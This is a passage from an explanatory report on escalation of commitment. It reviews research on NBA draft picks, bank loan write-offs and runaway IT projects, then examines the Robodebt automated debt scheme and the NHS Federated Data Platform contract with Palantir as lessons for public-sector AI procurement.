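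Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, tested whether teams gave more playing time to players drafted earlier, even when they performed no better. They took players from the first two rounds of the 1980 to 1986 drafts and predicted each player's minutes in a season from his draft number and his performance the year before. They measured performance by scoring, toughness (such as rebounds and blocked shots) and quickness (assists and steals), and allowed for injuries, trades and playing position. Each later place in the draft was associated with about 23 fewer minutes in a player's second season and 14 fewer in his fifth. Of two equally good players drafted ten places apart, the earlier pick would therefore play about 230 more minutes in his second season, or nearly three more a game. Teams also kept their early picks for longer.

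Camerer and Weber expected this effect to disappear under closer examination. Weak teams pick first, so an early pick may play more because his team has nobody better. Draft order may also reflect abilities that the statistics miss, or popularity with fans who buy tickets. Escalation also seemed unlikely because managers have little chance to hide a mistake. Performance is visible every night, and owners work closely with the managers who choose the players.

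They gathered data on 229 players from the 1986 to 1991 drafts and first repeated the original analysis. The results were almost the same, at 22 minutes per draft place in the second season and 11 in the fifth. They then added the quality of each player's substitutes and a ranking of the players that a television analyst had published before each draft. The effect remained, although it faded sooner. They had also hoped to add popularity, measured by the price of players' trading cards, but could not because after 1990 the cards of all but a few stars sold for the same basic price.

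Their most demanding test had two steps. They first predicted a player's performance in a given season from his earlier performance, his draft number and the other controls. They then put this prediction into an equation for playing time, which in simplified form is

M = α + β·P + δ·D + other controls

where M is minutes played, P the predicted performance and D the draft number. P already contains whatever draft order reveals about how well a player will perform. If teams use draft order only as a guide to performance, δ should be zero. Instead, each later place cost a player 14 minutes in his second season, falling to 2 in his fifth, and the effect was statistically distinguishable from zero only in the second and third seasons. A gap of ten places was then worth less than two minutes a game, about half of what Staw and Hoang's method had suggested.

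This is the best field evidence described here for the sunk cost effect, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. The prediction P is what a team with accurate beliefs would expect. A team that was too optimistic about its new player, or slow to learn from his results, would also overplay him for a couple of years, even if it ignored what it had given up to get him. Camerer and Weber point out that such optimism is likely, because the team that most overrates a player is the one most likely to draft him.

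Some of Camerer and Weber's other checks gave the sunk cost explanation little support. If a team overplays a player because it spent an early pick on him, the effect should weaken when he moves to a team that did not draft him, but they found no reliable sign of this. Teams had also begun to guarantee first-round players' salaries, which should have increased any commitment to them. Yet after Camerer and Weber controlled for draft number, first-round players got slightly less playing time than second-round players in all four seasons, though in most seasons the difference could have been due to chance.

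A player's salary stays relevant every season, even after people forget his draft number. The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) describes a test that used salary instead. When two players performed equally well, the better-paid one got slightly more playing time. Salary is also an imperfect measure, because a team may pay more for qualities that the statistics leave out, such as good defending.

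The speed at which the effect shrank may be the most useful result for an organisation that has bought a disappointing AI system. After three seasons, draft order had no detectable influence on minutes played. Coaches got a clear measurement of their choice several times a week, whereas the council learns about its repair system from complaints and a quarterly report. If feedback is what weakens the effect, the council should expect it to last longer.

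### Bank loans

When a borrower stops paying, a bank can make a provision by setting money aside against the likely loss. Later it can write the loan off, removing it from its accounts as an asset. Both steps reduce reported profit and in effect admit that somebody at the bank lent badly. An executive who approved the loan might therefore delay them, while a successor would have less reason to.

Staw, Barsade and Koput tested this in *Escalation at the credit window* (1997), using nine years of data on 132 California banks. Turnover among senior executives predicted loan-loss provisions and write-offs. They also checked whether boards were dismissing executives whose loans had gone bad, but provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover.

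The bank loan evidence is the closest field counterpart to the responsibility contrast in Staw's original experiment, and it concerns real losses. But new executives differ from old ones in more than responsibility. Camerer and Weber note that they may simply hold a different opinion of the same loans, just as not everyone who inherited a choice in the laboratory had preferred it. They make the same objection to two smaller bodies of evidence. In one, supervisors' ratings of employees depended on whether they had hired them. In the other, people who had founded a business invested more in it than people who had bought one. New executives also have another motive to recognise losses quickly, because losses in their first year will look like their predecessor's fault and make later years look better.

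Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* examines Indian banks, where chief executives leave at a fixed retirement age, so bad loans cannot have caused the departures. New chief executives increased provisions for future bad loans, as the California results would suggest, but they also cut lending. Share prices fell after these changes. Sarkar rejects the explanation that the old executives had been evergreening, or lending more to struggling borrowers so that their existing loans appeared sound. Evergreening is the form escalation would take in a bank, so the extra provisions may owe more to the new executives' own views or incentives than to any commitment of their predecessors. Replacing the decision-maker changed the decision in both countries, but that does not show that the new decision was better.

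Accounting rules can also encourage persistence. *Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* (2025) describes how India's regulator responded to the global financial crisis by letting banks restructure troubled loans without classifying them as nonperforming. Previously a bank had to make provisions for a restructured loan, which reduced its profit. Under the new policy it only had to disclose the amount. Even an executive with no attachment to a loan might therefore keep supporting a failing borrower, since doing so would not immediately reduce the bank's reported profit.

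### How often IT projects escalate

Software projects are the most similar of these cases to an AI deployment. In 1992 California began building a computer system to track child support payments, under a $75.5m contract with a completion date of September 1995. The project ran into cost overruns and political disputes, but until 1997 the state's information technology department carried on as if nothing were wrong. The state cancelled the project in November 1997 after spending $100m directly, and estimates of the final cost went as high as $345m.

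*Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) recounts this case and examines whether it was unusual. Trade surveys offered only a rough guide. *Identifying and Preventing IS Project Escalation* (Mann and Keil, 1995) cites estimates that between 30 and 65 percent of such projects become runaways. Keil and colleagues instead wrote to 2,231 American information systems auditors, reasoning that auditors would be more candid about troubled projects than the people running them. The survey drew 579 replies, a response rate of 26 percent.

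The survey defined an escalated project as a troubled one that kept receiving resources although the auditor thought the organisation should have stopped or redirected it. Estimates of how common these were came from 361 auditors who had at least three years in the job and had worked on at least five projects. On average, 1.92 of an auditor's last five projects had escalated, or 38 percent. The auditors estimated that 30 percent of all the projects in their careers had escalated, and 38 percent of projects across the industry. Escalation lasted 21 months on average, from when the project began to escalate until the organisation ended or redirected it. In half of the projects it lasted 15 months or more.

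These figures cover troubled projects that continued for any reason. Keil and colleagues deliberately included cases in which the person in charge ignored bad news and cases in which that person never learned of it because subordinates concealed it. Only some of the projects would therefore count as escalation in the psychological sense, and talking about sunk costs would not help a manager who has never seen an honest progress report.

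Each auditor also described one project in detail. A random 70 percent were asked for a project that had escalated, and the rest were asked for one that had gone smoothly.

| | Escalated projects | Smooth projects |
|---|---|---|
| Completed and successful | 23% | 84% |
| Only partly completed | 23% | 2% |
| Abandoned before completion | 18% | 4% |
| Average budget overrun, among projects that had one | 156% | 18% |
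| Average delay, among projects that had one | 133% | 22% |

Much of this contrast comes from the instructions. Auditors filling in the comparison form had to choose a completed project that had run so smoothly that they never thought of stopping it, so a high success rate was almost guaranteed. The top row is more informative. It shows that 23 percent of the projects that an auditor had wanted to stop or redirect ended in success. The manager may have been right to persist with some of these projects, and a late change of direction may have rescued others.

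The researchers also looked for attitudes that distinguished escalated projects from the others. The best predictor was a wish to finish, measured by remarks such as "we have come too far to quit now." It correctly classified more than 70 percent of each group, and did better than measures of sunk cost, self-justification or career worries. This agrees with Conlon and Garland's radar experiment, where progress towards completion mattered and past spending hardly did. But managers have no reason to argue against quitting when a project is going well, so such remarks would be rarer on smooth projects whatever motivated them. The auditors also had trouble separating money from progress. Their answers about whether a manager felt there was "too much invested to quit" matched their answers about completion so closely that the researchers dropped the question.

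### Failed cases and hidden information

Researchers choose cases like Shoreham because they ended in disaster, and this makes persistence look worse than it is. Suppose that 100 projects run into serious trouble, all of them continue, and 60 recover. Someone who studies only the 40 disasters will find a manager who ignored warnings in each, but will miss the 60 managers who ignored similar warnings and succeeded. To learn how often persistence is a mistake, researchers have to select projects when the trouble starts, before anyone knows how they will end.

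The auditors' survey and the basketball data avoid this problem to some extent, but no field study can fully observe what a decision-maker knew. Continuing a project may also be worth more than it appears because of what it teaches. Camerer and Weber imagine a restaurant chain that is renovating one dining room as a trial. If costs rise until finishing the room is no longer worthwhile for that restaurant, the chain may still be right to finish, since it will learn whether to renovate all the others. Someone who saw only that restaurant's accounts would record this as escalation. The same argument would justify continuing in the council's first district only if the rest of the city really waits for the results.

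Other information is private because revealing it would harm the person who holds it. Kanodia (1989) argued that managers escalate to protect their reputations, since abandoning a project reveals that they chose badly. Camerer and Weber draw testable predictions from this kind of account. Managers should escalate less when they own the firm, are near the end of their careers, or have superiors who already know how able they are. Self-justification gives no obvious reason why ownership would reduce escalation, so comparing owner-managed firms with others would be a way to tell the two explanations apart.

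Escalation can occur without any mistaken decision. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) simulates an organisation that makes no such mistakes yet keeps committing resources to a project past the point where benefits equal costs. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an online essay, argues that the convincing examples of sunk cost bias mostly come from organisations and probably have causes outside psychology, such as competition. That explanation is plausible for Shoreham, given what LILCO stood to lose by stopping, but less so for basketball, where a team that overplays a weak early pick harms its own chances of winning.

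Researchers can mislabel a project even when they have all the figures. In *The psychology of project termination*, Werner Meyer asked 482 people with project management experience whether to continue a project with a planned cost of $25m and an expected return of 30 percent, or $32.5m in all. The cost had since risen to $33.5m, and 308 chose to continue. Because the project would now lose money overall, Meyer attributed this largely to optimism. In one version, the company had already spent $20m and could recover $10m by stopping. Stopping would have freed $23.5m, the $10m plus the $13.5m not yet spent, while finishing would have brought in $32.5m. The people who continued may have given optimistic reasons, but finishing was $9m better on these numbers. In the version where the company had spent only $5m, the advantage was just $1.5m, so a manager with a good alternative use for the money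 should have stopped.

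## Robodebt: an automated debt scheme with its savings already in the budget

Robodebt was the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare payments that people had supposedly received in error. It began in 2015, stopped relying on its central method in November 2019 and closed in June 2020. It was unlawful and cost more than it saved. Whereas LILCO had to justify money it had already spent on Shoreham, the Australian government had to account for savings that it had budgeted for but not yet made. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes.

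The scheme applied a fixed rule, whose main step was a division, and used no machine learning. It is still relevant to government use of AI because a savings forecast can protect a machine-learning model from cancellation just as easily as it protected this scheme. The Commission also warned that future AI programs could do greater harm, since governments can deploy them quickly and widely and would find it harder to work out what had gone wrong.

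### How the department calculated a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that people get help in the weeks when they need it. The tax office had only the total that each employer had paid over a longer period. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the Commission's own overview, explains how the scheme turned one into the other:

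1. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, obtained the earnings that a person's employers had reported to the tax office.
2. Its system compared them with the earnings the person had declared.
3. If the two differed, DHS wrote to the person asking for an explanation online.
4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year.
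5. Wherever this average was high enough to reduce the benefit for a fortnight, DHS treated the difference as a debt and could add a 10 percent penalty.

Take a fruit picker who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. (All sums are in Australian dollars.) For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, correctly declares no income and receives $500 a fortnight. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, which is simpler than the real rules. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and assumes that she earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. On that income her benefit would have been

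$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

DHS therefore concludes that it overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in all. The penalty brings the bill to $6,435, although she owes nothing. Confirming online that she earned $26,000, the correct figure, would not have helped because the system would then have averaged it.

She would have needed payslips from up to five years earlier to clear herself, but DHS's website had told people to keep them for six months. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would have looked at her file, contacted her and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. DHS still had the legal power to ask employers, but it now left her to get the details herself. It also deliberately omitted the compliance division's telephone number from its letters so that people would have to reply online.

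### From an internal proposal to a budget measure

A summary of the Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, traces the idea to a DHS compliance branch under pressure to review more cases. In June 2014 the branch proposed using averaged income and wrote that the law did not prevent this. It had misread the law, which allowed averaging only in specific circumstances.

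Two warnings came before the end of the year. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the legislation, advised that a debt based on averaging might not comply with it. DHS also compared averaged debts with debts its staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95 percent differed. The comparison did not measure the size of the errors, but it should have ended any confidence in the method. If DHS had stopped at this point, it would have lost little more than the hours it had spent on the proposal.

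By January 2015, Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services, had made it clear that he wanted savings and had described himself as a "strong welfare cop on the beat." A DSS official strongly advised against the proposal. DHS responded by removing references to averaging from its draft brief. The version Morrison signed on 20 February still stated that the law would have to change. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed and that the scheme would not change how DHS assessed income.

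A change in the law would have had to retrospectively alter the rules under which people had received benefits years before. The Commission thought Parliament and the public would have opposed it. Officials who insisted that the law had to change would therefore have had to tell a new minister that he could get his saving only after a political fight, if at all. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

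In the May 2015 budget, the government expected the package containing Robodebt to save $1.7bn over five years, mostly from income matching. Officials had assumed that 866,857 reviews would yield $1.1bn, or about $1,270 each. But a mismatch between two sets of records does not necessarily mean that someone was overpaid. DHS had also already been reviewing about 20,000 of the most suspicious files for each year, and the Commission considered that those reviews had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

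### Why stopping looked like new spending

When a government enters a saving in its budget, its plans for the following years assume that the money will be there. Ministers may use it to offset new spending or to support a promise to balance the budget. Cancelling the scheme, even if it is failing, then appears in the budget as new spending equal to the savings still to come, and whoever cancels it has to find that money elsewhere.

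Suppose the $1.7bn was due in equal parts of $340m a year, and a minister considered stopping Robodebt after one year. The minister would have to explain a $1.36bn gap in the budget. Over its life, the scheme delivered about 8.5 percent of the savings that successive budgets expected from it. At that rate, four more years would fill only about $116m of the gap, before running costs.

The remaining $1.24bn or so was never going to arrive, but it is counted in the budget only as a cost of stopping the scheme, just as the council's manager counted his £3m. If the minister continues, the same shortfall will appear gradually, perhaps under another minister. A corrected forecast would remove most of this distortion because it would show the gap whatever she decided. But somebody has to ask for the correction, and the people best placed to ask may have promised the saving.

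The Commission's findings support this explanation. It concluded that the measure went ahead before its designers thought it was ready because savings were needed to offset spending in the 2015 budget. It also wrote that when the online system launched a year later, it was "never an option to stop" because of the focus on savings and on fulfilling promises.

### The pilot, the missing checks and the expansion

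DHS had an early chance to correct the forecast. In May and June 2015 it ran a pilot with 2,600 people, and about 60 percent did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. In the full scheme, anyone who failed to respond could be given a debt calculated from averaged income. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, but a November email recorded that it would not go to her. The Commission thought that either she had preferred to hear the results orally or her subordinates had been afraid to give her bad news. Acting on the pilot would have meant going back to Cabinet within a year of the budget to withdraw a saving.

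In the first version of the scheme, from July 2015, staff still carried out the reviews. The online version opened on a small scale in July 2016 and fully in September, when DHS went from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. It had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year. DHS had not properly evaluated the pilot or the manual version, or tested the screens on the people who would use them.

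The forecast savings depended on taking compliance officers out of the process. This made the scheme hard to repair as well as to stop. Putting the officers back would have prevented many wrong debts, but paying them would have used up much of the saving.

Staff had noticed the problem by then. Early in 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her supervisor and others that the process did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt properly. By December newspapers were carrying many reports of people disputing their bills, and the national welfare council had written to the minister to explain why averaging gave wrong answers. That month the government approved further welfare savings from its election programme, which contributed significantly to its plan for a balanced budget. It also extended the reviews from the original three financial years to eight.

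By 27 January 2017 DHS had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those the online system had dealt with. The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point, which would have saved it money as well as sparing the recipients. The old manual reviews were still a workable alternative, so the country as a whole was not locked in. For the people in charge, however, stopping meant admitting error, possibly paying refunds, and leaving a shortfall in a budget that they had just enlarged.

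Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, made the system easier to use and had staff carry out a manual step before it averaged anyone's income. He did not reconsider the use of averaging. The Commission accepted that he believed the Cabinet decision bound him, but found that he could still have investigated the problems and taken them to a senior colleague. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families regarded the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

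DHS's own statistics gave it poor feedback on the scheme. It reported that about 80 percent of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the rest a 20 percent error rate. Both sides were too generous to the scheme, because a person who never saw the letter and received a bill based on averaged income would have counted towards the 80 percent. The figure measured how often DHS billed people and was little guide to how often the bills were correct.

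By 2018 the scheme had moved far from its original purpose. That year DHS brought in agency workers to handle calls because the online process that was supposed to replace staff had failed. In June, Tudge's successor, Michael Keenan, approved a proposal to let DHS stop people with Robodebts from leaving the country.

Each new debt the scheme raised added to the refunds the government might have to make. Like a sunk cost, the existing liability was no reason to continue, except for someone who hoped no court would ever rule on the debts.

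### The courts and the bill

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, had been setting aside debts based on averaged income since 2016. In March 2017 one of its members held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS did not appeal, but it only recalculated debts in individual cases, ignoring the wider reasoning, and kept averaging. This was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave DSS draft advice that the practice was not permissible. DSS paid for the draft but never had it finalised.

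Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, DHS recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But its lawyers also recommended asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The advice took five weeks to reach the minister. In November the government settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to show that a debt existed. The scheme had continued through almost three years of public complaints, but a lawsuit ended it by setting a date by which the government had to defend its method or give it up.

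The government refunded $746m to about 381,000 people and cancelled the unpaid debts. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put the unlawful debts at a total of $1.76bn against some 526,000 people. The table gives the Commission's estimates of the scheme's effect on the budget.

| Robodebt, 2014–15 to 2021–22 | Amount |
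|---|---|
| Savings budgeted | $4,772m |
| Savings delivered | $406m |
| Cost of running and winding back the scheme | $971m |
| Net cost | $565m |

That net cost predates the largest settlement. The government settled an earlier class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin, and recipients shared about $112m in 2022. According to The Conversation, the Commission's findings led to an appeal with new claims, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475m in compensation. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) puts the total at up to $548.5m, including legal and administrative costs. Adding that amount would nearly double the Commission's net figure.

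The Federal Court approved this settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers administering it expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start on individually assessed claims in mid-2028. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4bn. That figure appears to include the refunded and cancelled debts, which the government had no right to collect.

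### Escalation, concealment or politics

Escalation cannot explain how Robodebt began, because DHS officials took averaging out of the Cabinet papers before the scheme had lost any money or anyone had a public decision to defend. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell of DHS and Serena Wilson of DSS had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that in 2017 Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Commission did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Campbell.

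The scheme lasted partly because the Ombudsman was deceived. In April 2017 he reported that its rules reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics from then on. Keenan, for one, said he had relied on it. Some of those who kept Robodebt going were therefore like the managers in the auditors' survey who never received an honest progress report.

The first months of 2017 look most like escalation. The Commission found that the government chose to "double down", attacked complainants in the media and maintained that nothing about the system had changed. It also found that Campbell stopped staff from answering an acting secretary's request for legal advice, out of concern that the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful. Self-justification would explain this behaviour, but so would fear of being found out.

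The period after Campbell left DHS in September 2017 is a better test, because her successor, Renée Leon, had no part in creating the scheme. Leon asked early on whether DHS had made an error, and its chief counsel assured her that it had not. The Commission noted that candid advice would have raised the question of why the chief counsel had not given it in 2017. The chief counsel was among the four people the anti-corruption investigators cleared. Replacing the decision-maker did little to help while Leon depended on an adviser who had an earlier position to protect.

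In March 2019, after 18 months in the post, Leon told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain" and persuaded him to drop a passage about legality from his next report. The Commission called this misleading, but it also credited her with taking the first steps to end the scheme later that year. Leon said that when she recommended an apology, the minister, Stuart Robert, replied that the government would "double down." The Commission thought he probably used the phrase, but meant that the government would look for other ways to recover debts.

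Political incentives explain more of what happened than escalation does. They were present from the beginning and applied to every new minister and official, including those with no past choice to justify. The Commission attributed officials' failure to give Morrison frank advice in 2015 to pressure to meet the government's budget expectations. Concealment then kept the facts from several people who might have stopped the scheme.

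Campbell accepted that the Cabinet proposal was apt to mislead but said her failure to correct it was an oversight. The Commission did not believe this explanation. Robert said that Cabinet solidarity obliged him to defend the scheme. The Commission replied that nothing compels ministers to make statements they know to be false.

In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) maintains that he followed departmental advice that turned out to be wrong. The Royal Commission held that he should have asked why a change in the law that was necessary in February was no longer needed by March. The anti-corruption investigators disagreed, holding that a minister could rely on his departments and that Morrison had no reason to realise the proposal was misleading.

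If ministers may rely on the papers they are given, those papers need to include bad news. The Royal Commission recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether the law must change, and that departments document the assumptions behind their forecast savings so that the finance department can test them. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process. These measures should catch some bad forecasts before they enter a budget. But none of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations would require a government to revise a saving already in its budget when a pilot shows that the forecast was wrong.

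## The NHS and Palantir: from an emergency data store to a contract until 2029

Unlike Robodebt, which faced a deadline only because of a lawsuit, England's National Health Service (NHS) had a deadline in its contract with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The first term ran until March 2027, and ministers had to decide by December 2026 whether to continue. They extended the contract until 2029 after a review reportedly found it impractical to replace Palantir in time.

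The contract is for the NHS Federated Data Platform. In a briefing for MPs, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, Powell (2026) describes it as an overlay on the systems that NHS organisations already have. For example, hospital staff scheduling an operation may have to check one system for what the patient needs and another for a free operating theatre. The platform shows both together without copying everything into a central database. Each participating NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other services) and integrated care board (a body that plans and pays for care in its area) has its own version. NHS England, the national body that awarded the contract, runs another.

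Analytic and AI tools run on top of this software. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS* (2026), a written answer to an MP, lists their uses as summarising information, reducing administration, improving workflows and helping to build data pipelines. A hospital that left the platform would have to move or replace these tools, so its choice of data software also limits its later choices about AI.

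### From £1 to £330m

In March 2020 the government urgently needed to know how many beds, ventilators and staff hospitals had. Palantir supplied the software for a Covid-19 data store, reportedly for £1. NHS officials said at the time that they would close the store once the outbreak was contained. Instead, the work continued under further contracts.

| Date | What the NHS bought from Palantir | Value |
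|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Emergency work on the Covid-19 data store | £1 (reported) |
| Mid-2020 | An extension | £1m |
| December 2020 | Two more years | £23m |
| Turn of 2022–23 | Six more months | £11.5m |
| June 2023 | "Transition and exit" | £25m |
| November 2023 | The Federated Data Platform, for up to seven years | Up to £330m |

The first five contracts came to about £60m. None of the extensions lasted longer than two years, but the annual price rose from £11.5m under the December 2020 contract to £23m under the next one. The platform could cost £47m a year, although it covers many more organisations. The work continued even after the campaign group Foxglove successfully challenged the secrecy of the pandemic deals, a challenge that its spokesman Hegarty (2026) recalls in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*.

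Under the June 2023 contract, the NHS paid Palantir to move the pandemic work to whichever platform won the competition then under way. Paying an outgoing supplier to help with a handover is normal, but Palantir was also competing to be the new supplier, and it won five months later.

At a hearing in June 2026, transcribed in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the Labour MP Ben Coleman accused Palantir of using low bids and free advice to win public contracts that customers cannot easily leave. Liebowitz and Margolis had described such below-cost pricing as a cure for lock-in, but any supplier that expects to recover the money later can use the same method. A £1 price fits Coleman's description, but it is also consistent with a company helping in an emergency. Palantir won the main contract in an open competition, though it had already run the national store for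 three years.

The mistaken forecast was about how long the NHS would need the store. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, told the committee that the pandemic had shown the benefit of a better national picture of health data. So keeping something like the store may have been right. But officials who expect to close a system within months have little reason to hold a competition first or to plan how to move to another supplier.

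### The protections in the contract

By 2023 NHS England was aware of the risk of lock-in, and its *Contract explainer* lists several protections against it. NHS England committed to only three years from March 2024, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more. It can export its data at any time, and the contract includes exit planning and terms for moving data and services to another supplier or back to the NHS. NHS staff develop and maintain many of the national products to reduce reliance on outside engineers. Patient record systems remain separate from the platform.

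The NHS also owns what it commissioned, including the canonical data model, a standard way for every trust to describe things such as dates, patients and beds. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the product the platform runs on. As a further protection, Palantir must provide bridging support for up to 24 months if the contract ends, so that the service can continue (Hegarty, 2026, *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*).

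These terms are good on paper. They were about to matter at the time of the June hearing, nine months before the contract's first period was due to end.

### What the hearing revealed

Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer of NHS Greater Manchester, represented a network of people in similar jobs and told the committee that organisations which had relied on spreadsheets and written records were benefiting from the platform. Layla Moran, the committee's chair, asked whether those starting from very little were also most at risk of staying locked in, and he agreed. Palantir sells an all-in-one product, whereas more experienced organisations have often built their systems from separate parts and can replace one without breaking the rest.

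Greater Manchester's care board had done this and did not need the platform, although hospitals in the area use some of its tools. Under the same national contract, some organisations therefore have a real alternative and others have almost none, a difference that an average across the NHS would hide.

The right to export data also doesn't extend to all the tools that trusts use on the platform. Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault where each trust has a safety deposit box and can use the bank's tools. A trust that changes banks can take the contents of its box, but has to leave behind some of the tools it used to build them. Moran asked whether the NHS would discover this only when it tried to leave, and Hennessy said yes.

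Nigel Shadbolt, who chairs the Open Data Institute, advised the NHS to ensure that its data model contained none of the supplier's intellectual property and to get a warranty to that effect. He also pointed out that Palantir had learned a great deal about how hospitals work and what they need from their data. The Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley, who had studied the contract, said that it assigned "know-how" entirely to Palantir. If so, a new supplier would still have much to learn from scratch even if the NHS exported every record it holds.

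The protection that in-house skills gave was weakening. Hennessy said that digital specialists the NHS needed had left through voluntary redundancy, at a time when the government was halving the size of care boards. Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England official in charge of the platform, confirmed that there would be fewer people, and said the plan was for many digital staff to work in regions and trusts instead. The NHS needs such people to maintain the platform, and would need them even more to judge rival bids and move to a new system.

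Moran asked whether the NHS had a programme of work to establish what disruption leaving Palantir would cause. The health minister Preet Kaur Gill said it did, and Bhayat said this was the contract review, which would examine how to exit. But Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer for NHS England and the health department, said officials could work through the risks only after ministers had decided to leave, held a competition and chosen a winner.

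This reasoning is circular because ministers needed to know how disruptive leaving would be before they could decide whether to leave, and officials could not tell them until they had decided. Thompson was right that a detailed migration plan depends on the new supplier, but much of the preparation doesn't. The NHS could list every connection to the platform, find out which locally built tools depend on Foundry and try moving one trust's data and tools to another system. Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) reports that a coalition including the association has called for an exit plan now, rather than after the government has chosen a replacement.

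### The time needed to replace Palantir

Coleman asked Bhayat several times whether a new supplier could be in place by March 2027 if ministers decided against an extension. Bhayat would not prejudge the review and finally said he had no answer. The last procurement had taken more than 15 months. He thought changes in the law might allow a different process, but did not say how much time that would save. Thompson said moving from one system to another usually took one to three years.

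NHS England had to give only 90 days' notice if it was not extending the contract, so the decision was due in December 2026. But if a new procurement took as long as the last one, it would have had to start by December 2025 for a new contract to be signed by March 2027, with no time to install anything. The hearing took place six months after that start date, when NHS England still had time to give notice but not to complete a procurement of that length by March 2027.

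Witnesses disagreed about whether it was too late. Hennessy thought it was not, provided the NHS was clear about what it wanted and did not necessarily buy everything in one package. Shadbolt and Scobie thought alternatives existed but doubted there was enough time. Gill noted that the government had recently left other Palantir contracts, including one for the Homes for Ukraine scheme. This is evidence that departments can leave Palantir, but a single housing scheme is a much smaller undertaking than a platform used at 139 trusts.

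Meanwhile, the NHS was extending the platform. In April 2026 an MP asked what plans the government had for it after February 2027. The Department of Health and Social Care replied that it expected all providers and care boards to join and start using its core products by 2028/29, well after the first term ended. Bhayat told the committee that this was not compulsory and that trusts with better tools could keep them, though he accepted that the original guidance had said "should". The platform was becoming harder to leave as it gained users, because each trust that joined and retrained its staff would be another to move if ministers decided to switch.

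The right to leave in March 2027 was therefore of little use unless someone had started preparing a replacement in 2025. The council's cost of leaving rose while its managers hesitated. NHS England had limited its legal commitment to three years, but its practical dependence grew throughout that time.

### The dispute over the "break clause"

MPs and campaigners often described the decision as whether to use a break clause. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), for example, urges the government to use it. At the hearing, Coleman argued that the contract had no such clause and would end in March 2027 unless the government chose to extend it, and Gill agreed. Powell explains that "the break clause" is a common name for the option of not extending.

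The name probably caught on because of the notice period. Hennessy thought so, since somebody had to give notice that the contract was ending, although extending it also took a deliberate step.

The two descriptions put the burden of argument on different people. Those who want to keep Palantir have to show that it deserves two more years if the contract ends by itself, while critics have to show that leaving is worth the disruption if it runs until somebody breaks it. Gill accepted Coleman's account of the contract but still put the burden on critics, saying that the government needed "legitimate, clear reasons" to change supplier. The framing experiments suggest that such a difference in presentation can affect what people choose, though there is no way to tell whether it did here.

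News of the decision continued the confusion about the contract's length. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere hükümeti, ABD merkezli yazılım şirketi Palantir ile sözleşmesini 2029'a kadar sürdürecek*, relaying the BBC, reported that the contract was originally planned to run until 2031 and that ministers had declined to end it early. By that account, stopping in 2029 shortens the contract by two years, but the contract will still run two years longer than the three years NHS England had committed to.

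Continuing was always easier in practice, because many hospitals had come to rely on the platform to schedule patients and would still have patients to schedule the day after the contract expired. An expiry date can force ministers to make a decision, as it did here, without providing a replacement system.

### Uptake and benefit

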